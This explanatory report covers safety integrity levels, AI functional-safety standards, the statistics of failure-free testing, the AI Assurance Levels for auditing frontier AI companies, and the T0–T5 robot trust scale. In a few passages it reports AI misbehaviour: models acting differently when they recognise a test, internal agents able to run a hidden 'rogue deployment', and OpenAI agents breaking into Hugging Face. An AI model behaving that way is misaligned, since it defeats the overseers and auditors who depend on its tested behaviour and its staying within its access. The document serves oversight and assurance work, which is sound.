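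Redmill seems right about the logic. In defence of the standard, a regulator has to approve or reject a safeguard before decades of use have revealed its failure rate, and good development practice is some of the best evidence available at that point. "Developed to SIL 3" would be a more honest label, because it gives the required level and the process without implying that anyone has measured the achieved level.

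His objection to the "SIL 3 pump" also applies to certified parts. Suppose the vessel's safeguard has a sensor, a computer and a valve, each of which fails once in 2,000 demands. Each part is within the SIL 3 range. But the safeguard fails if any one of them fails, which happens about three times in 2,000 demands, so the complete function reaches only SIL 2.

The figure for the valve also depends on the plant. Valves and similar devices account for at least half of the dangerous undetected failures in these systems, according to offshore industry data that Coleman cites. A safety valve may sit in one position for years while residue builds up inside it, so the same model could work reliably on a gas line but stick on one carrying something like syrup. Regular tests can reveal a stuck valve, but the maker cannot know how often the owner will do them.

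Redmill wants component suppliers to provide a small safety case instead of just a SIL. It would describe how rigorously they developed the part, who assessed that work and how independently, what the tests found, and how the part has performed in use. A buyer would still have to assess the new system, but could start from the supplier's safety case. IEC has moved some way towards this. Its draft allows developers to apply the standard to part of a safety function, but gives no final SIL for that part. It also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that the equipment has achieved.

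Reusing equipment in a new setting can create new risks even if it works exactly as before. One of Redmill's examples is a fire system that releases a smothering agent. Its designers may have concentrated on never missing a fire. In an unstaffed computer room, a false alarm would be expensive. In a crowded nightclub, it could cause a stampede or smother the guests, so the system reduces one risk but adds another. A SIL set for the computer room does not cover the nightclub, because the people who set it did not have to consider what a false alarm would do to a crowd.

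Requiring a higher safety integrity level (SIL) does not make a system recover faster after a failure, and Abbott Risk Consulting warns that it can make the system less reliable. The extra monitoring can malfunction and shut down working equipment.

Redmill thinks SILs are unnecessary, since a company can state the failure rate it needs and choose development methods to suit. The pressure vessel example supports this view, because "1 in 2,000" was the safer instruction to give the supplier. But he does not want to abolish SILs, because he accepts that "SIL 2" is easier to say than a number of dangerous failures per hour and that too many standards now use the term to get rid of it. A SIL is also a convenient way to look up the right development methods.

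### Safeguards that learn

Machine learning creates a problem for a method that relies on careful development. In conventional software, someone specifies what the program should do, programmers write it, and reviewers check the code against the specification. A neural network instead learns most of its behaviour from data. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) warns that a model will be wrong if its training data leaves out important cases. If the network keeps learning after release, its behaviour also moves away from what engineers tested. When the report was published, some safety standards explicitly forbade the use of AI.

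The report sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can justify its use:

- In Class I, existing safety standards are enough.
- In Class II, they cover only part of the problem, but developers can fill the gap with additional methods, such as further testing and verification.
- In Class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

One product can have components in different classes. The ordinary code that runs a neural network may be in Class I, while the learned model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

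The report also classifies AI by its relation to the safety system. The AI may be part of that system, be used only to develop it, be able to affect a safety function indirectly, or be separated from safety functions so that it cannot affect them. Class III technology is acceptable only in the last case. A Class III network may therefore choose which box the shop robot picks up, as long as it cannot interfere with the safeguards.

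AI outside the safeguard can still change the required level. Suppose the chemical plant replaces its ordinary controller with a learned one that is more efficient but lets the pressure climb too high once a year instead of once every ten years. To keep bursts down to one in 20,000 years, the safeguard now has to reduce the risk by a factor of 20,000, so the required level rises from SIL 3 to SIL 4. An update to the controller could also raise the required level, even if the safeguard itself doesn't change.

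A simple, conventional safeguard around a learned system is probably the best option where it works. For example, a distance sensor can slow a robot's arm whenever anything comes close. But it cannot distinguish a pushchair from a trolley, or detect that stopping would leave a crate hanging over a baby. If safety depends on recognising such things, the safeguard may need a learned component, and engineers have much less experience in justifying the use of one.

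Committees are still writing the detailed rules. The international committees for AI and for functional safety are jointly preparing the main document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part sets requirements for AI within safety functions, for conventional safeguards around AI, and for AI tools used to develop safety functions. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

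The next edition of IEC 61508 relies on this work. The 2025 draft covers Class I software directly and Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It does not cover Class III software, although engineers may still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs it. The final vote on IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. Until then, the 2010 edition applies.

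Carmakers already have ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, which explains how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems and has separate sections on their architecture and data. It also covers a kind of failure that relays never had, in which every part works as designed but the network gives a wrong answer because its training did not prepare it for the scene it encountered. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full international standard. Railways have moved more cautiously. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to the European standard for railway software, adds guidance on machine learning but leaves the core requirements unchanged.

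Kindermann runs functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, a German sensor maker. In a mailing-list post, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), he wrote that if he had to defend using AI in a safety function today, people would ask why he had taken the risk. He added that he may one day have to explain after an accident why he had not used it.

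## How much evidence each level demands

The most direct evidence that a machine meets its required level is a long record of use without a dangerous failure. Simple statistics show how long the record has to be, and for the higher levels it is usually longer than anyone can wait.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose the shop robot's speed limiter has run for *n* hours without a dangerous failure. That is encouraging, but a limiter that fails once every 10,000 hours on average could easily get through its first 1,000. We therefore need to know how high the failure rate could be and still plausibly produce this record by luck.

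If a system fails with probability *F* in any hour, the chance of *n* failure-free hours is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. A common convention is to rule out any *F* that makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *F*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *F*), which is very close to 3/*F* when failures are rare. After *n* failure-free hours, the system's owner can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour.

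| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | One machine, day and night | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours (weakest SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 2 weeks |
| 1 in a million (weakest SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million (weakest SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3 years |
| 1 in 100 million (weakest SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
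| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

These figures are best cases. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the limiter fails once during the test, the first row rises from 300,000 hours to about 470,000. The calculation also assumes that the test hours resemble real use and that the machine stays the same throughout.

Some industries aim for the last row. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss a requirement that airliners suffer less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, a figure that leaves out software faults. They argue that nobody can confirm that a software-dependent system has reached such a rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software most strongly at SIL 4, even though the standard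 also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### The 275 million miles

Driverless cars are the best-known example. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars killed people at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

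That looked out of reach at the time. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in American cities with nobody at the wheel. It now drives millions more each week, so it has almost certainly passed 275 million. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death over those 271.3 million miles, compared with about 58 expected for average human drivers on comparable streets.

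This is strong evidence that the cars cause fewer serious injuries in those cities, but it does not settle the question about deaths. The 275 million figure applies only to miles without a death, and Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. The record covers surface streets in places with little snow. Waymo also pools the miles from all its software releases, because each release has too few on its own, so some of the record comes from software the cars no longer use.

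Nearly all of those miles came after Waymo had put driverless cars on public roads. Kalra and Paddock argued that nobody could collect so many miles before release. That still holds, so somebody had to use other evidence to decide that the cars were safe enough.

### What fills the gap

Breaking the problem into parts can reduce the testing needed. Suppose the shop wants the robot to hit someone less than once in a million hours. Testing this directly would take 3 million failure-free hours. But if door records show that a cleaner is near the robot for only 1 per cent of the night, the limiter can fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the target, because only one failure in a hundred would happen with the cleaner nearby. Showing this takes 30,000 failure-free hours, or four months for ten robots.

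An independent reviewer should then ask how soon anyone would notice a broken limiter. If the limiter can fail on Monday and stay broken until the cleaner walks past on Thursday, the multiplication is wrong and the robot is much more dangerous than it looks. The engineers who built the robot may well miss this, so someone else should check the analysis.

Careful development also counts as evidence, although it can't easily be converted into a failure rate. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes research on how much confidence driving adds to what engineers had beforehand. The post presents this as more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's approach, because nobody would build a car without taking precautions first.

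Suppose, for example, that after reviewing the design, engineers are 90 per cent sure that the limiter fails only once in a million hours. They think there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a serious flaw and fails once in 10,000 hours. After 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of the serious flaw falls to about 0.6 per cent, because a flawed limiter would have had only a 5 per cent chance of running that long without failing. The engineers are now more than 99 per cent sure of the one-in-a-million rate, which would take 3 million hours to show by testing alone.

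That confidence depends heavily on what the engineers believed at the start. If a third possibility is that the limiter fails once in 300,000 hours, then 30,000 hours without a failure are barely evidence against that possibility. According to the post, some claims of great safety still rest on far too little evidence.

### Safety cases

A safety case puts all this together. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the shop robot, the main claim might be that it will injure someone less than once in a million hours at night, with crates of up to ten kilograms and one particular version of its software. Beneath that would come narrower claims, each with its own evidence:

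- People are rarely near the robot (six months of door records).
- The robot detects anyone who comes close (tests with people standing, crouching and wearing dark clothes).
- The arm then slows in time (laboratory measurements).
- The robot finds a broken limiter within an hour and stops (circuit analysis and deliberate faults).

The argument also has to include the reasons these claims together are enough. A reviewer can challenge any part of the argument, for example by asking what happens if a child hides behind a shelf. If the shop starts moving heavier crates, the manager can see which measurements the engineers have to repeat.

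The narrow wording of the main claim matters. The approach in the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) begins with explicit claims, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to release new software. It breaks down the hazards, sets criteria for each and checks the evidence before the cars carry anyone. Some of that evidence comes from simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo later uses its mileage to check whether this process works. That seems the right order, though Waymo is assessing its own simulation.

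A safety case can be long and well organized and still be wrong. The company that writes it usually wants to release the product, and collecting evidence for a claim is easier than looking for reasons the claim might fail. A safety case's value depends largely on who reviews it and how much they are allowed to see.

### Why AI test results are weaker evidence

Tests of AI models are harder to interpret than a pressure test on a valve, from which an engineer can learn something about how the valve will behave in the plant.

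The model may have seen the test questions during training, which researchers call *contamination*. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student who has peeked at the exam paper. It can happen by accident, when test questions end up in the vast amounts of text that developers collect for training, and it raises the score without making the model any better or safer.

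Developers can also choose which results to show. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) cites research finding that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would still be about two standard deviations above the average, and a reader who saw only that score would be badly misled.

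Models also change quickly. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days. If a fleet of 100 robots ran day and night and received a new model that often, each model would be used for 264,000 hours. Even with no failures, that is too little to rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours, the weakest row of the table.

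Gomez and colleagues judge that evidence about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest. Evidence about the systems around it, such as access controls and logs, lasts longer, and evidence about how the company makes decisions lasts longest. Even a well-run committee can approve a dangerous model if it relies on poor-quality test results, so an auditor with limited time should not concentrate on the committees.

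The 3/*n* rule also does not hold when someone deliberately looks for failures. If a chatbot refuses 30,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests, we can say that fewer than one in 10,000 such requests would succeed. But an attacker does not choose requests at random, and can keep rewording one until it works. Models may also act differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

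### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors consider more than test scores and examine the company as well as its models. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much confidence such an audit justifies. The Common Criteria do something similar for security products, as do JARUS's low, medium and high assurance levels for drones. The AALs apply to "frontier" AI, which means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

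| Level | Access | Duration | Scope | Possible deception | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with some filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | One AI system and the decisions about it | Auditors largely take the company's word | All frontier developers, as a minimum |
| AAL-2: moderate | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs and training data, safety cases, staff interviews | Months at least | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | Auditors check samples but assume no active deception | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
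| AAL-3: high | Full access to all models, training data, relevant staff and decisions | Several years | The whole company | Auditors can find most concealment, but not the most sophisticated | Nobody yet |
| AAL-4: very high | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Continuous | The whole company, including its computing hardware | Auditors assume a determined and well-funded cheat | Nobody yet |

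For example, "the most advanced developers" could mean companies that in the past year have produced a system no more than three months behind the state of the art.

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such testing would catch a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, but not one that takes skill to bring out. At AAL-2, auditors rerun some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they are examining is the one customers use. They can catch sloppiness or a company that shows only its best results, but they could still miss a problem in a system they did not sample.

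AAL-3 is the lowest level at which auditors have a good chance of finding a large training run that the company has kept quiet. They do this partly by accounting for the company's computing power, since a hidden run would leave a gap in the records. But Brundage and colleagues would not expect someone who thinks the company will cheat at every opportunity to rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high. AAL-4, which is meant for that person, involves several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers, and destroying sample chips to look for tampering. It could be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

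The scope of an audit widens at higher levels because an accurate finding about one system may not hold for the whole company. A developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while staff use a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. Someone may connect the audited model to a new tool the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous when combined. The public service may be very secure while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, sit on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor approved.

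### When a lower level is the right choice

If an error in the audit would do little harm, a company would probably do better to spend its money on fixing known problems than on a higher assurance level.

An AAL-1 audit also covers more of a small company than of a large one. If a start-up makes one system and does little else, the auditor sees most of what the company does. The same audit of a company with dozens of internal models would leave most of its risk unexamined.

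Speed is another reason. With a new release every 110 days, a four-month audit of one model would finish after its successor had come out. A three-week audit could at least inform the decision to release the model. Deeper access also carries risks, because each additional person who can see a model's weights increases the chance of a leak.

A higher level makes more sense where the possible harm is great or the company has strong reasons to cut corners. Leading developers tend to meet both conditions.

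### Audits since January 2026

No developer appears to have published an audit with an AAL grade. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

The more extensive one is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how the models were used internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without humans knowing. An audit of a public product would probably not have revealed this.

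The exercise's four-week window is typical of AAL-1, but its coverage of internal models and their use goes beyond that level, so no single level describes it well. Each AAL combines access, duration, scope and independence, and a real audit may well be strong on one and weak on another. Readers could not see this from a single number unless the auditor also reported each part separately.

The other pilot comes from AVERI, an institute that Brundage founded in January 2026 to promote such audits. It tackled a practical problem. An outside tester normally has to send its secret questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could read them, or else ask for the model's weights, which developers almost never hand over. In August, AVERI and Google tried a way round this with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model:

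1. Both sides approved the code that would run the test.
2. Google supplied the encrypted model and AVERI the encrypted questions.
3. A sealed part of a Google computer ran the test, so that neither side could see the other's material.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, and gave Google a confidential report.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation with its own questions, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, which makes PySyft.

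The pilot showed that the method can work on a real commercial model. A 2024 demonstration had used the long-obsolete GPT-2 and five rows of data. But MINT Research lists some important gaps. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services verified the sealed computer, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The partners published no safety score, so the public learned only about the method. The test used a kind of hardware check from AAL-4, but it covered one small model and a narrow set of questions, which is much less than even AAL-2 requires.

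### Who could do the higher levels, and who would check them

Nobody can perform an AAL-4 audit today, as some of the technology is still under development. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could verify claims about AI without unrestricted access to it. AAL-3 would need several accredited firms, paid by someone other than the company they audit, but Brundage and colleagues were still calling for an accreditation programme when they proposed the levels. METR is probably the closest to having the experience for AAL-2, perhaps with specialist firms for security and biology. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI wants to run first pilots and leave regular auditing to others.

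Demand is growing faster than this supply. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. In Illinois, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will need yearly independent audits from 2028. A company could meet a duty to hire an auditor with a few weeks of shallow testing unless someone also specifies how deep the audit must go.

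Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though her firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from strict accreditation. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit supervisor that would have government-approved standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) raises a different objection, that the field has enough frameworks but lacks the right content. The AALs also lack some of this content, because they set out how thoroughly an auditor should look but not how good a safeguard has to be. Two auditors working at AAL-2 could find the same weakness in a company's filters and disagree about whether it matters.

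Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants auditors to examine how developers train a model as well as the finished product, because warning signs may appear during training and disappear before release. Developers do not always allow this. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' actions from about 1,300 transcripts. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. An AAL-3 auditor, as Brundage and colleagues describe the level, would have had the authority to investigate that.

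An auditor that depends on fees from the company it examines has a reason to be lenient. Brundage has suggested that the industry pay into a common fund, or that companies pay for their audits but not choose the auditor. AVERI refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives, but it accepts credits for using models from several of them, including Google DeepMind, whose model it tested.

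## Combining capability and assurance in one level

Before letting the robot near customers, the shop manager needs to know both what it can do and how well anyone has checked its safety. Capability levels and assurance levels each cover only one of these. A single label for both would be convenient, and the T0–T5 scale for robots is a direct attempt to provide one.

### The T0–T5 scale

SparkLab, part of Xspark AI, published the scale in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* on 28 July 2026. Xinyu Yang and Tianxing Chen led the project, and their co-authors include researchers at Tsinghua University, Peking University, the University of Hong Kong and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou). The paper defines a trustworthy robot as one that keeps completing its tasks while the risk stays within acceptable limits. This excludes a robot that is harmless because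 it refuses every job, as well as one that finishes every job but occasionally injures someone.

Besides the task and setting, a T level depends on the robot's body and its authority structure: who may give it orders, what it may do without asking, and who can stop it. If the retailer fits a new gripper or lets customers give the robot orders, someone has to reassess the level, even if the software hasn't changed.

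Assessors consider five dimensions:

- *Capability adequacy*: whether the robot does the job well, fast enough and in varied conditions.
- *Safety and residual risk*: how often it breaks safety limits, how badly, and who is exposed.
- *System assurance*: whether its sensors, computers, hardware protection and fallback functions keep it under control when something fails.
- *Evidence sufficiency*: whether proofs, statistics, tests and field records support the claim for this robot in this setting.
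- *Deployment governance*: who monitors the robot, who can intervene, and what happens after an incident or an update.

"System assurance" mostly covers what JARUS calls integrity, the quality of the safeguards, while what JARUS calls assurance is closer to "evidence sufficiency".

| Level | What the evidence supports | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| T0: None | No claim, however good the demonstration looks | Possibly a lot, and possibly undisclosed |
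| T1: Constrained | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within hard limits on speed, force and workspace | Supervise continuously and handle anything abnormal |
| T2: Partial | Selected skills, with monitoring and a controlled response to known faults | Stand ready to step in quickly |
| T3: Conditional | A complete task under validated conditions, including recovery from specified problems | Help when the robot asks |
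| T4: High | Several tasks in a validated domain, including a set of foreseeable failures | Need not respond at once to those failures |
| T5: Sustained | A claim that stays justified as tasks, software and conditions change | Review each change and restrict the robot where necessary |

Suppose a crate slips while the shop robot is lifting it. At T2 the robot recognises the slip and stops, and an employee deals with the crate. At T3 it corrects its grip, or calls for help while there is still time to avoid dropping the crate. At T4 it can set the crate down safely even if nobody comes and its network connection has failed. T5 requires an organisation that checks, after each change of software, equipment or site, whether the old evidence still holds, but it does not require the robot to handle the crate any better.

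To move up a level, a robot needs stronger safeguards, evidence and governance as well as greater ability. A very general robot could therefore stay at T1 or T2 because nobody monitors it properly, while a narrow industrial machine could support a T4 claim in a tightly limited and thoroughly tested domain.

A robot can also lose its level if its evidence expires, its monitoring becomes unavailable, an incident remains unresolved, or its configuration or operating domain changes. If the shop's monitoring service goes down, the robot may drop a level that day even though the robot itself has not changed.

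The researchers propose these levels for analysis, not as a certification scheme, and leave the numerical thresholds to standards for each field of use. They report no empirical validation. Nobody has yet shown that two assessors would give the same robot the same level, or that robots at T4 injure fewer people than robots at T2.

### The weakest-link rule

On this scale, neither high capability nor tight restrictions are enough alone, because a robot must both do its job and have its risks controlled. The researchers therefore use a weakest-link rule, which caps the T level at what the least well-supported safety-critical dimension can justify.

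To see its effect, suppose an assessor rates each dimension from 0 to 5. These ratings are invented, because the researchers describe each T level as a whole and do not set separate requirements for, say, level 3 evidence.

| System | Capability | Safety | System assurance | Evidence | Governance | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop robot | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Cheaper rival | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
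| New prototype | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3.2 |

The shop robot and its rival are both rated T2, so a buyer who sees only that rating cannot tell that the shop robot mainly needs more testing, while the rival needs work on everything.

The mean separates those two, but it ranks the shop robot equal to the prototype, which nobody has properly tested. For a decision about safety, that is the worse mistake. The missing tests also cast doubt on the prototype's other ratings, because nobody can know that it deserves a 5 for safety.

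Taking the minimum gives developers a reason to fix their worst problem first, since nothing else raises the level. It also means that one harsh rating can lower the overall level. Suppose all five dimensions deserve a 3, and an assessor has a 10 per cent chance of marking each one a level too low. The overall level will then be too low 41 per cent of the time, and too high only if the assessor overrates all five. This bias towards caution is probably what most people want from a safety label, but it grows with the number of dimensions. With eight, the level would be too low 57 per cent of the time, so a level 3 may be harder to get on a scale with more dimensions.

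NASA considered both an average and a minimum when it wrote rules for computer simulations after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Managers wanted to know how far to trust a simulation before making a decision that could affect human safety or mission success. Babula, Bertch and colleagues describe the resulting scale in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*. It rates eight factors from 0 to 4, including how well the results match real data, how good the inputs are, and how qualified the staff are. Early drafts combined the factors in a weighted average. At the final review in 2008, NASA's Engineering Management Board replaced the average with the minimum, on the principle that a simulation is only as trustworthy as its weakest factor.

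NASA's 2008 standard required analysts to report all eight scores alongside the overall score, which was the lowest of the eight, and recommended comparing each score with the level the project wanted. The standard also used averaging within five of the factors, combining a score for evidence with a score for peer review that could count for up to 30 per cent. A factor with no adequate evidence and the best possible review could therefore score 1.2.

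### Why averaging levels goes wrong

Averaging a system's evidence and capability levels gives a result that depends on how the levels happen to be numbered. Suppose one system has level 1 evidence and level 5 capability, and another has level 3 for both. Both average 3, so they tie. If a committee then renumbers the top level from 5 to 8, perhaps to leave room for new levels later, the averages become 4.5 and 3, even though neither system has changed and each dimension still ranks them the same way.

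Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, uses Stevens's classification of scales to explain why adding or multiplying levels is an error. Names of fruit only sort things into kinds. Places in a race also put them in order. Temperatures have meaningful differences, and weights have meaningful ratios as well. Levels, like places in a race, only give an order, so their sums and products have no defined meaning.

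In failure mode and effects analysis, a common way of finding weak points in a design, engineers rank a failure's severity from 1 to 10 and multiply this by other rankings, including one for how hard the failure is to detect. A deadly failure with rankings of 10, 2 and 2 scores 40, while a minor one with three 4s scores 64 and gets attention first. Krisper objects that easier detection can greatly reduce the score without making the hazard less severe.

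Adding levels can work if each step on every scale multiplies the risk by the same factor. Moving up one step on exposure and down one on severity then leaves the risk unchanged. The three ratings that carmakers use to find an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) are roughly logarithmic, so their sum has some meaning. But the steps are vague. In the standard's examples, an exposure rating of 2 covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and 3 covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. It is unclear which rating applies to a situation met six times a year. Engineers have a strong incentive to argue for a lower rating, because it could reduce the requirement from ASIL D to ASIL C, which Krisper says halves the development effort.

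Taking the minimum gives the two systems scores of 1 and 3 whether the committee labels the top level 5 or 8, because finding the lowest rating requires only that the levels be ordered. But it also means comparing ratings across dimensions, which assumes that level 3 evidence and level 3 capability are in some sense equivalent.

That assumption can fail. Suppose robot A has level 4 capability and level 2 evidence, and robot B has level 3 for both. Their minimums are 2 and 3, so robot B ranks higher. The committee then splits evidence level 1 into three finer levels, so the old level 2 becomes 4 and the old level 3 becomes 5. Robot A's minimum is now 4 and robot B's is still 3, so robot A ranks higher even though neither robot has changed.

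The remedy is to define the dimensions together, so that level 3 evidence means the amount of evidence a robot with level 3 responsibilities needs. The T0–T5 scale seems to aim at this, because it requires more evidence as capability increases. But somebody still has to work out how much evidence each level needs in each field of use. Until then, two assessors could apply the weakest-link rule correctly and get different levels.

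### What risk matrices have taught

A risk matrix also combines two ratings into one level, and researchers have studied it far longer than any robot scale. It is a table with the likelihood of a hazard along one side and its severity along the other. Each cell has a label such as low, medium or high, and is often colored green, yellow or red.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a typical risk matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks often share a cell, and sometimes the smaller risk gets the higher rating.

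Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses a matrix from an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The matrix classes both leaks as frequent, but it classes the severity of a one-ounce leak as negligible, so it rates the first machine medium and the second high. Yet the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

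Risk matrices do worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common, which is the usual pattern. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05 has one high rating and one low rating, so it counts as a medium risk. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 has two low ratings, so it counts as a low risk. But multiplying severity by frequency gives 0.035 for the "medium" risk and 0.14 for the "low" one. Under these conditions every medium hazard is a smaller risk than every low one, so a manager deciding which of the two to address first would do better choosing at random than following the matrix.

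In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) checked how much this matters in practice, using 12 infections that Canadians could catch from donated blood. The severe infections were mostly the rare ones, which is the pattern Cox had warned about. The low-risk category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix put none of the 12 in the wrong order. The researchers produced a reversal only by adding invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to make them.

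Krisper wants to replace matrices with full calculations of probability and loss. That would fix the arithmetic, but somebody would still have to choose the severity figures, and the ranking can depend on them. Vatanpour and colleagues multiplied frequency by severity and gave Epstein-Barr virus, which 90 per cent of donors carried, a risk of 90. HIV, which one donor in a million carried, got 0.1. They had judged HIV to be 1,000 times as severe as Epstein-Barr. If they had judged it to be a million times as severe, HIV would have had the higher risk.

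Practitioners tend to be more forgiving. Talbot (2018) argues that a matrix helps people in a workshop discuss risks, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. In a reply to the critics, Talbot largely accepts their findings but objects that they study the matrix separately from the work people put into it. This is a fair defence of using a matrix in a workshop, but it does not help a buyer who was not there and sees only the final colour.

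Cox also worked out what a sound matrix would need. Every risk with the top label should exceed every risk with the bottom label, a small change in a rating should not move a hazard straight from bottom to top, and risks with the same label should be roughly equal. According to Krisper, no matrix can fully achieve this. For a matrix with three even steps on each side and three labels, only one arrangement comes close enough to satisfy Cox's rules:

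| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High frequency | Low | Medium | High |
| Medium frequency | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Low frequency | Low | Low | Low |

Each cell contains the lower of its two ratings, so the table follows the weakest-link rule. This makes sense because a product is small if either factor is small. The label in the only consistent arrangement still depends on the lower rating alone with four steps on each side, but not with five. The match therefore partly supports using a minimum, but only on a short, coarse scale.

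The numbers on a scale also affect how people read it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which nearly 1,300 people answered questions about imaginary flood risks. Each step on the likelihood scale was about five times as likely as the one before. Some participants saw the steps numbered from 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Those who saw 1 to 625 averaged 15.1 correct answers out of 24, compared with 12.4 for those who saw 1 to 5. Many people in the 1 to 5 group presumably treated the steps as equal.

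This solution doesn't work for most AI and robot scales, because nobody knows how large their steps are. Letters might be better than digits, since few people would try to average a B and a D.

### Why parts do not add up

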